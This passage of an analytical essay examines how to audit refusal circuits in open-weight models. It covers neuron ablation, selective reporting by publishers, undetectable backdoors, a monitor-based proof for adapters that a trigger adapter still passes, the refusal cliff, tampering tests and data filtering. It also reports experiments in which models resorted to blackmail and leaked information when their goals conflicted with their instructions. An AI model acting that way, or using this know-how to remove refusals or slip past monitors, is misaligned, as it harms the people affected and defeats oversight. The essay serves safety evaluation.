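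He and colleagues prove that if D* is zero, the chance of certifying the claim is at most α, however many trials the auditor runs. This can happen even when the claim is true. Suppose a publisher claims that a model has no second refusal mechanism, and such a mechanism would respond only to a kind of prompt that the auditor never tries. As with the hidden objectives that Seth and Sankarapu discuss, the auditor's data would be the same whether or not the mechanism existed, so more prompts of the kinds already tried could not settle the claim.

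## Looking for what the specification leaves out

A specification can be accurate and still incomplete. Every neuron it lists may affect refusals exactly as the publisher predicts, even if it omits other neurons, attention heads or whole categories of request. Some omissions come from the limits of the search, while others may suit a publisher who wants to pass the audit.

### Gaps in the Qwen3-4B circuit

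Liu and colleagues report one gap themselves. The circuit they found with prompts about suicide shares only about two-thirds of the fifty neurons on the general list. It lacks the most important neuron on that list, which scored about a third higher than the second. The most important neuron in the suicide circuit ranks 11th on the general list.

Liu and colleagues also ran 17 suicide prompts after ablating the general list. The model's wording became firmer on seven of them. They suggest that the ablation removed neurons that soften general refusals and left the suicide-specific ones intact. This is doubtful because, in their own ranking, the top five neurons in the suicide circuit are all in the general top 20. The ablation therefore silenced them too, and the model still declined those seven requests. These refusals must depend on the rest of the suicide list or on something that neither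 list includes. Ablating the suicide list would help settle which, but the paper reports no such test.

The search also can't find everything that makes the model cautious. As Liu and colleagues ablated more neurons, the model went from stock apologies to warnings about harm, and then to arguments against the request's premise. It still gave warnings after they had ablated 500 neurons. The researchers attribute the warnings to attention and to information that the residual stream carries past the feed-forward layers, neither of which their method examines. They may be right, but more than 349,000 feed-forward neurons had not been ablated, and some of those could produce the warnings.

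### Testing by category, language and length of conversation

A pooled average can hide an omission like this. Suppose ablation lowers the logit gap by 60% on 190 prompts and has no effect on ten about suicide. The average fall would be 57%, almost the same as Liu and colleagues report for their 200 held-out prompts. They call their effect uniform across categories such as cybercrime and harassment, but the evidence they cite is a small p-value in each category. Those p-values show that every category has some effect, but they don't show that the effects are equal.

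Findings differ on how much of the refusal mechanism different categories share. Kasliwal and colleagues found large overlaps between their masks, while Eswar and colleagues found one group of weight rows for hate and crime and a largely separate one for medicine and law. Kasliwal and colleagues also found that their crime edit raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusals of harmful health prompts from 50% to 90%, while their health edit raised them only to 80%. This also suggests sharing, but the figures appear to come from ten prompts, and an edit that made the model more cautious about everything would produce the same pattern. The auditor should therefore test each category separately.

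There is less evidence about language. Kasliwal and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues, *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. A list of neurons may not work in every language, even if one direction does. Most of Liu and colleagues' list changed when they used a different refusal word, and Chinese openings could change even more of it. Language and refusal also interact in Qwen3-4B, where a mild push towards answering in Chinese widened the refusal gap and a strong one roughly halved it.

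The only evidence about conversation length concerns sycophancy. Liu and colleagues studied neurons involved in second-guessing a claim in Qwen3.5-2B, a smaller model. When they challenged the model's correct answers to 30 factual questions, the intact model gave in 36.7% of the time, and ablating 20 neurons reduced this to zero. But when the user's first message contained a false claim, ablating ten neurons reduced the rate at which the model corrected it from 51.5% to zero. The circuit that made the model give in when challenged also helped it correct false claims. Refusal neurons may not behave this way, but an auditor who tests only single requests wouldn't find out whether they do.

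Five categories, two languages and two conversation lengths give 20 combinations. If the claimed success rate is 90% and the true rate is 98%, each combination needs at least 58 trials on average, or nearly 1,200 in total. The auditor can test each combination at the usual 5% error level and, if all 20 pass, assert that the claim holds in all of them. If the claim is false for any combination, that combination has at most a 5% chance of passing its test.

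### When the publisher wants to pass

A publisher can make a weak circuit look strong without reporting any false numbers. If ablation stops refusal on 300 of 500 prompts, a publisher who reports only 200 of those 300 can claim a 100% success rate. A subtler method is to report only a favourable category. Kasliwal and colleagues' highest refusal rate, on hate prompts, and their lowest, on health prompts, both came from edits of the same model, Google's Gemma-3-12B, so a report on hate prompts alone would be accurate but misleading.

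The choice of scorer matters just as much. The measured rate of harmful compliance after ablating the fifty neurons can be low or high, depending on how the scorer treats warnings and unclear replies. A publisher could use the higher rate to argue that the circuit matters and the lower one to argue that the model is safe.

A publisher can also improve its chance of passing by repeating a test and reporting the best result. When Eswar and colleagues scored the same edits a second time, the refusal rates differed by 1 to 8 percentage points. If a publisher tries 20 independent combinations of prompts and scorers, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

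A summary can mislead without bad intent. Kasliwal and colleagues conclude that their edited models refused 0.6 to 12.8% of harmless prompts, but their main table includes a model that refused 15.8%, above even the relaxed 15% limit they set for legal prompts. Readers can catch this only because the paper includes the full table. Eswar and colleagues handled a similar problem well. In one of their 70 combinations of model, method and category, no setting met their limit on over-refusal, so they relaxed the limit and flagged the result.

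Four measures would make selective reporting harder. The first is registration, in which the publisher deposits a dated copy of the specification before the audit, along with the prediction, the scorer and the rule for excluding prompts. This prevents changes after the results are in, but the publisher may already have run many tests in private and registered only the claim that did best.

The auditor should therefore choose the prompts after registration and keep them private until the test ends. The publisher may reasonably worry that the auditor will pick unfair prompts or replace them halfway through. To guard against this, both sides can agree on the categories and the sampling method, and the auditor can publish a hash of the prompt file before the test and the file itself afterwards. The next audit will need new prompts, because a developer could train a later model on the old ones.

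The auditor should search independently for components that the publisher didn't name. The search should cover each category separately and include attention heads, since Liu and colleagues cite research that located safety behaviour in Llama-2's attention heads. Finding a second list of components that also works doesn't prove the publisher was dishonest, because refusal circuits can be redundant. But the publisher should then narrow any claim that the first list is the whole mechanism.

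Both sides should also publish their failures. Liu and colleagues tried to switch the output language of 19 models from English to Chinese and succeeded in three. They list the other 16, including one that met their two measurable conditions for success but produced nonsense. If they had published only the three successes, readers couldn't have seen that the conditions don't fully predict the outcome.

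### Why inspecting the weights can't settle it

Someone could also have deliberately hidden a backdoor in the model, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A model with a backdoor might refuse every harmful request in an audit, then comply when a request includes a secret phrase. Random testing would almost never find the phrase, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵ possible phrases of five tokens.

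*ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, 2026) cites a series of theoretical results that limit an auditor's ability to find the backdoor by inspecting the model's weights. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that someone can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. Proofs of this kind assume, as much of cryptography does, that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer to solve.

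Training usually starts from random numbers. Roughly, the idea is that a dishonest developer replaces some of them with numbers that look random but contain a secret pattern, which later serves as the trigger. If finding the pattern is as hard as one of those mathematical problems, an inspector who reads every weight can still do little better than guess whether it is there.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) describe backdoors that are statistically undetectable. In cryptography, a "statistical" guarantee normally holds however much computing power the inspector has.

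A proof like this applies only to the kinds of model it describes, so it doesn't show that every released chat model could contain such a backdoor, or that any does. Dahlem and Vieira point out that the results also assume the inspector has no trusted original for comparison. An auditor who has one can compare the two sets of weights, but no such original exists when a publisher trains a new model from scratch. Inspection can still find many hidden mechanisms, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

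### ServeGuard's alternative

Dahlem and Vieira of Red Hat AI propose that the publisher build a component so that one precisely defined hidden channel can't exist, and then prove that it can't. The component is an adapter, a small set of weight changes that a third party supplies for a public model. Their adapter changes the value matrices in attention, which determine what information a head copies from each token.

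Suppose a company runs a safety monitor that computes Mx, where x is the residual stream and M is a fixed matrix. If a change δ to the stream satisfies Mδ = 0, the monitor's output stays the same. An adapter that responds to δ therefore uses a signal the monitor can't detect.

The adapter is a product of two matrices, BA. A extracts numbers from the stream, and B turns them into a change in what the head copies. ServeGuard requires that

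A = CM

for some matrix C. Whenever Mδ = 0, the adapter's response is then BAδ = BCMδ = 0, whatever B is.

For example, suppose the stream contains two numbers and the monitor reads only the first, so M = (1, 0). An adapter with A = (3, 0) passes, because A is 3 × M. An adapter with A = (3, 1) fails, because every multiple of M has a 0 in second place. If the stream changes by δ = (0, 5), the value the first adapter extracts stays the same, and the value the second extracts changes by 5.

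Searching a finished adapter for this channel works badly because adapters without a backdoor use the same directions. The monitor that Dahlem and Vieira studied in GPT-2 misses 640 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions. A random adapter had 91% of its strength in those 640 dimensions, as geometry predicts (√(640 ÷ 768) = 0.91). An adapter trained without a backdoor had 88%, so a high percentage is not evidence of a backdoor.

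The publisher may want to keep A secret, so ServeGuard uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that A = CM without revealing A or C. The publisher first commits to both matrices. A hash of the commitment then determines ten random vectors, and for each vector r the proof shows that (A − CM)r = 0. If A doesn't equal CM, the chance of passing all ten checks is about 1 in 2¹³⁰, provided the cryptography is sound. As in registration, the order matters because the publisher has to fix the claim before seeing the test.

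The proof for GPT-2's 12 layers took 555 seconds to produce and 4.1 seconds to check. The restriction did little harm to ordinary training. On two sets of instructions, restricted adapters for the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 achieved 98 to 99% of the improvement of unrestricted ones. When the adapter's weights are public, the secrecy adds nothing because anyone can check directly whether A = CM, but the design is still useful.

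The guarantee is very narrow. It treats the public base model as trusted, so a proof for an adapter to Qwen3-4B would not rule out a backdoor in Qwen3-4B itself. It covers only the value matrices, so it does not cover the fifty refusal neurons, which are in the feed-forward layers. It also depends on the monitor, because even with a perfect adapter, the base model may respond to signals that the monitor misses. In one test, this response was zero with a monitor designed around the value matrices, but 89% of its full strength with a randomly chosen monitor.

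Dahlem and Vieira built a GPT-2 adapter that had a trigger but used only directions the monitor covers. It passed every check, yet it affected the output seven times as much on the trigger prompt as on other prompts. The monitor had access to the signal, but the proof doesn't require it to identify the signal as a trigger. They therefore warn in their ethics statement against treating a pass as a comprehensive safety guarantee.

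A publisher could try something similar for refusal by naming one way around the circuit and designing the model to exclude it. Saying that the model excludes every way around the circuit would be a universal claim, with the difficulties such claims bring.

### Would a published circuit help people remove refusals?

A detailed list of refusal components is useful to auditors, but it might also help someone who wants a model that never refuses. Researchers who produce such lists have made different decisions about what to release.

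Eswar and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that their method could in principle remove refusals as well as add them. They consider the added risk negligible, because the methods they build on are published and tools for removing refusals are already public. They say they will withhold any masks or code designed for removal, and release only checkpoints that refuse more. That last promise contradicts their plan to release all 70 edited checkpoints, because five of them, made with the MeanActivation selector, refuse fewer harmful requests than the original model.

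Kasliwal and colleagues plan to restrict their masks to vetted people, but this may offer little protection because they also write that anyone can verify their edit's location and size from the files they release.

Liu and colleagues print their top 20 neurons for Qwen3-4B and provide lists of 500 for each of 16 models. Their paper has no ethics statement, but it describes the method as "poorly suited as an attack tool" because the ablated model still refused nearly all harmful requests. That argument relies on a single model and a disputed way of scoring its replies.

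The reply that tools for removing refusals already exist is convincing for small open models. Without using a circuit specification, people have published dozens of checkpoints that have had their refusals removed, so publishing a specification for such a model probably adds little to what they can do.

The same reply is weaker for a model trained to resist existing tools, because a precise specification might reveal what those tools fail to find. None of these papers measures how much a published specification would help. A fair test would need careful controls and would compare what people achieve with and without one.

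A publisher could give the full list to several independent auditors and publish only the list's hash and the auditors' results, including failures. Everyone else would then have to trust the auditors, which gives up much of the benefit of open weights. Withholding the list would be pointless for Qwen3-4B, because its most important neurons are already public. For a much more capable model whose refusals withstand existing tools, it would be the better choice until someone has measured the risk of publishing.

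## What a passed audit says about safety

A passed audit is evidence that, on the kinds of prompt tested, one checkpoint's refusals depend on the components the publisher named. People who rely on the model will have other questions, such as whether it refuses requests nobody has tried or stays safe after someone else retrains it. The circuit test helps answer only some of them.

### Refusal on new prompts

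If ablating a circuit removes refusals on held-out prompts, the model is using the same components to refuse requests that weren't used to find the circuit. That is a reason to expect it to handle similar requests the same way, but it doesn't show how often the model refuses. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, refused fewer than half of Kasliwal and colleagues' harmful crime prompts. A circuit responsible for all of those refusals would pass an audit, even though the model didn't refuse most of the prompts.

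The auditor has to measure the refusal rate separately, on the intact model, with fresh prompts in each category. This requires no access to the model's neurons. If a model refuses 299 randomly drawn prompts in a row, the auditor can claim at the usual 5% error level that it refuses more than 99% of such prompts, whatever mechanism produces the refusals.

### The refusal cliff

Internal measurements add more when a model fails to refuse and nobody knows why. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* studied this in reasoning models. The researchers trained a linear probe to estimate the chance of a refusal from the residual stream:

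P(refusal) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the stream at one token, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result to a probability. They trained the probe on 256 examples, a mix of refusals of harmful requests and ordinary replies to harmless ones, and it classified over 95% of validation examples correctly. They then applied it to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning.

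In several models with weak safety training, the score rose as the model reasoned and levelled off about as high as in safer models. It then dropped sharply over the last few tokens, where a fixed template closes the reasoning. The researchers call this drop the refusal cliff. Microsoft's Phi and the thinking version of Qwen3 showed little or no cliff.

Two of the models with weak safety training, both trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, gave harmful replies to 31.2% and 32.0% of plain harmful requests. The replies show that these models complied, but not that the refusal signal had been present until just before the answer.

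To find the cause, the researchers fed each attention head's contribution to the probe on its own. A few heads, mostly in later layers, pushed strongly against refusal. Ablating the top 3% reduced harmful replies to below 10%. They also tried to repair the two models by fine-tuning them on the 700 safety examples with the largest cliffs, out of about 40,000. Harmful replies fell to 3.0% and 5.0%, compared with 1.0% and 2.5% after training on the full set. The main results don't include a comparison with 700 randomly chosen examples, so the benefit of selecting by cliff size is unclear.

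The probe that the researchers use to measure an intention to refuse may instead measure whether the model has detected harmful content, because its two groups of training examples differed in subject as well as in the reply. If so, the models might have detected throughout that a request was harmful without ever being about to refuse it. The ablation result is stronger evidence because it shows that some heads suppress refusals.

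Seth and Sankarapu cite the cliff as a safety-relevant state that can't be seen in a model's outputs. They place it in the middle of the reasoning, but the original study found it at the end. A circuit test of Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched off doesn't cover the model with reasoning on. When reasoning is on, the auditor should also take readings as it ends, where the original study found the cliff.

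### Adversarial prompts

An adversarial prompt disguises a harmful request so that the model won't refuse it. For such prompts, a pass is mainly a warning, because if refusals depend on fifty neurons, any wording that keeps those neurons' activations low should weaken refusals, as the swapped letters did in Liu and colleagues' restoration test. The circuit test therefore indicates a possible weakness but doesn't show how easily someone could exploit it.

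Ordinary refusal rates don't establish whether a model is safe either. In the refusal cliff study, the eight-billion-parameter model gave harmful replies to 32.0% of plain requests and 19.0% of adversarial ones, while the seven-billion-parameter model did so for 31.2% and 38.0%. An auditor who saw only the plain requests would have rated the two about equal.

Further evidence must come from a direct test with adversarial prompts, and its result depends on how hard the testers try. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) call for testers to fix the number of attempts in advance. An attack that works 2% of the time has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

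### Later fine-tuning

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can add external safeguards, such as filters that block harmful requests and replies. These offer little protection once the weights are public, because the filters are separate programs and someone who runs the model on their own computer can leave them out (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*).

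Refusal is an internal safeguard, stored in the weights, but users can change the weights too. Fine-tuning on harmful examples can remove refusals, and even fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken them. According to Casper and colleagues, people can undo any model's safeguards with enough data and training, so a defence can only increase how much they need. The developer also can't withdraw a model once its weights are released. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after outside testers found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm, but it can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month.

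A circuit test describes the unmodified checkpoint, so a pass doesn't support any claim about modified copies. To support such a claim, the auditor has to modify some copies and test them.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including Qwen3-4B. They applied nine kinds of tampering, meaning changes to a model's weights or internal representations, and searched over 40 configurations for each combination of model and method. They scored the replies from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT. For each combination, they kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10%. Without this limit, some tampered models looked dangerous on StrongREJECT but may have lost the ability to give useful help.

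Every model scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT under at least one method, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist misuse or tampering. The scale also rewards detail and persuasiveness, so a score of 0.74 does not mean a 74% chance of harm. Its correlations with three other safety measures were moderate, between 0.54 and 0.71. Still, the benchmark provides no evidence that refusal in a model like Qwen3-4B survives deliberate tampering.

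Auditors should be wary of a developer's own figures for tamper resistance. Casper and colleagues note that papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, but in tests by other teams, the best defence resisted several hundred training steps.

### Easy to verify and easy to damage

A refusal mechanism concentrated in a few components is easier to audit, because there are few components to list and ablating them has a large effect that takes few trials to confirm. But the large effect also means that one small edit can disable the safeguard. A mechanism spread over thousands of components should be harder to disable, but also harder to specify and test.

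Some evidence fits this trade-off. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) tested the refusal direction in four reasoning models. Removing it increased harmful compliance in all four, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5 to 30%. Refusal seems harder to separate from general ability in these models. An edit therefore does more damage to other abilities, and an auditor would have more trouble telling whether it removed the model's refusals or broke the model.

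Fine-tuning weakens the argument because it can change every weight at once. One of the five defended models in TamperBench was trained to refuse during simulated removal of refusal, and it still scored above 0.74 under at least one form of tampering. Spreading refusal across a model may protect it from an edit aimed at one place without protecting it from fine-tuning.

Qwen3-4B doesn't fit the trade-off well. Its fifty neurons are easy to test, but ablating them mostly changed how the model declined requests. The model failed in TamperBench, but so did all the others, regardless of how their refusals work. A proper test would measure how concentrated refusal is in many models and compare that with how much fine-tuning each one withstands. None of these studies did this.

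### Dangerous knowledge

An ablation test can show that a model contains dangerous information, but not that the information is absent. If the ablated model gives accurate hazardous instructions, the original model already contained that information and its refusals kept it out of the output. If the ablated model still refuses or produces nonsense, it may contain just as much dangerous information.

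Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they removed text about biology topics that serve as a fairly harmless stand-in for bioweapons knowledge. Their simplest filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a list, removing 8.42% of documents in the main training stage. A more selective version used a classifier to keep some of the flagged documents in the final stage. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used in training, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

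They then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of text about the filtered topics, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. One of those later safeguards, circuit breaking, is unrelated to circuit specifications and trains a model to scramble its internal response to harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but didn't raise the filtered models' scores on the biology questions.

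The filtered models could still use information supplied to them, and did well on 1,000 questions that each came with a research abstract containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied abstracts.

Showing that a model lacks knowledge also requires a good test. On the original four-choice version of the biology test, always picking the longest answer scored 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

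*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested removing individual tokens, as well as whole documents, from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. At that size, a model trained with token removal needed 13 times as much fine-tuning to regain medical knowledge as one treated with RMU, a method for suppressing knowledge after training. A model trained with document removal needed only 1.5 times as much.

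Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined document filtering with active suppression in *DETER*. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. For models with about a billion parameters, they then counted how many tokens of medical papers it took for each model to match an unfiltered one.

| Method | Tokens needed to recover | Compared with document filtering |
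|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1× |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5× |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2× |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 million | 20.4× |

The relative gain is large, but 2.09 million tokens is only 0.010% of what the model saw in training, and every method eventually failed. When tested on medical questions rather than on predicting papers, the suppressed model ended up level with the token-filtered one. These budgets can't be compared with the 305 million tokens in Deep Ignorance, which measured answers to questions and used larger models and a narrower subject.

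O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not much fine-tuning. Each run took about 17 hours on two processors. They suggest that good data may be the real obstacle, since the biology dataset they used belongs to a collection of datasets and tests that cost over $200,000 to make. Nobody has yet tested how much the need for good data would slow a determined group.

Filtering also can't replace refusal training. Casper and colleagues conclude that it can keep a model durably ignorant of a scientific field, but doesn't durably prevent simpler tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests. A model may need some exposure to harmful behaviour to learn to avoid it. An audit therefore needs separate evidence about what a model knows and what it refuses.

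### Hidden aims

A refusal circuit explains what happens when a model declines a request. A model with a hidden aim could have an ordinary refusal circuit, so passing the audit is no evidence that the model lacks such an aim. Good behaviour under test is no evidence of this either.

Other internal tests are more relevant. Seth and Sankarapu describe a study in which linear probes caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But if only one response in 1,000 were deceptive, about nine in ten alarms would be false. They also describe a blind game in which teams with interpretability tools were better at uncovering a model's hidden objective than a team without access to the data. By their account, the teams differed in access as well as tools, so the game doesn't show how much the tools contributed.

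Public weights give outside auditors much of the access these methods need. But a probe is trained on known examples of deception and may miss unfamiliar kinds. A clean result would show only that the auditor looked for certain kinds of deception and didn't find them.

### Using tools

Models increasingly work as agents that search the web, run code or send messages over many steps, and little of the refusal evidence applies to this work. A command to a search engine, for example, may begin with none of the words that the logit gap compares. A harmful task can also consist of steps that each look harmless, so no single request triggers the circuit.

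Models sometimes behave harmfully without receiving a harmful request. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models from several developers resorted to blackmail or leaked information when their goals conflicted with their instructions. Giving the models a channel for escalating concerns substantially reduced the blackmail, but that channel is part of the surrounding system, and someone running an open-weight model may not install it.

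Tools can also supply knowledge that a model lacks, much as the abstracts did in Deep Ignorance. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether a large model searches a field less effectively when it knows nothing about it. To support a claim about safe tool use, an auditor would have to run complete tasks with the actual tools and score both the model's actions and its text. The circuit test could still help explain a refusal at one step.

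### Where the effort should go

Developers sometimes defend a release with a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. A circuit audit could strengthen one. Behavioural tests sample prompts but don't explain why the results should hold for untested prompts. A verified mechanism offers an explanation, and auditors can check whether the neurons it names respond to a new category of request. They can then test most heavily the categories where those neurons don't respond. After an update, they can look for a change in the mechanism before refusal rates change. When a model fails, internal evidence may suggest a repair, as it did for the refusal cliff. The basic test also takes little computing time.

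One argument for spending the effort elsewhere is that people can misuse copies of open-weight models that have had their safeguards removed. Thousands of these copies are already on Hugging Face, and an audit of the original model doesn't describe them. Tampering tests address this risk, but few developers report any. Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, with published adversarial fine-tuning tests from before its release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel add in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations. A circuit audit could draw skilled people away from tampering tests, and a pass could make a model look safer than it is. Barez and colleagues list both problems among the risks of interpretability research.

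For a decision about releasing weights, the case for tampering tests is stronger than the case for circuit audits. Learning that modest fine-tuning makes a model give dangerous help gives its developer a reason to delay release, but confirming that the developer's list of neurons is accurate doesn't help with the decision. A model that passes tampering tests may still be vulnerable to a better tampering method. Circuit audits take few enough resources to run as well, and they are most useful for explaining a failure that a behavioural test has found.

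### A sample audit statement

Ulurmak and Kurban recommend reporting capability, behavioural robustness and disclosure separately instead of merging them into one safety score. They also recommend validating internal measurements before treating them as measures of safety. An audit statement can follow the same principle by reporting the circuit result separately from any conclusions it might seem to imply.

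Suppose an auditor repeats the published tests on Qwen3-4B, using English prompts with reasoning switched off, and gets the same figures as Liu and colleagues. The statement could read:

We tested the Qwen3-4B checkpoint identified by the hash in the annex, using the precision, chat template and scoring rules listed there. All prompts were single requests in English, with reasoning switched off. On 200 held-out harmful prompts, ablating the fifty neurons named by the publisher lowered the logit gap by an average of 56.6% (95% confidence interval 52.8 to 60.4%), while ablating fifty random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2%. This supports the publisher's claim that the named neurons influence which refusal template the checkpoint uses. It does not show that they determine whether the checkpoint helps with harmful requests. On 520 other harmful requests, the ablated model gave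 296 warnings in place of stock refusals and 96 replies that we could not classify. We classed three replies as harmful compliance. The annex contains every reply. We did not estimate how often the intact checkpoint refuses harmful requests, or test adversarial prompts, other languages, long conversations, tool use, dangerous knowledge or hidden aims. We also did not test modified copies, and Hossain and colleagues found that tampering can make Qwen3-4B comply with harmful requests while it keeps most of its general ability. Our findings apply only to files that match the hash, and they do not establish that the model is safe.
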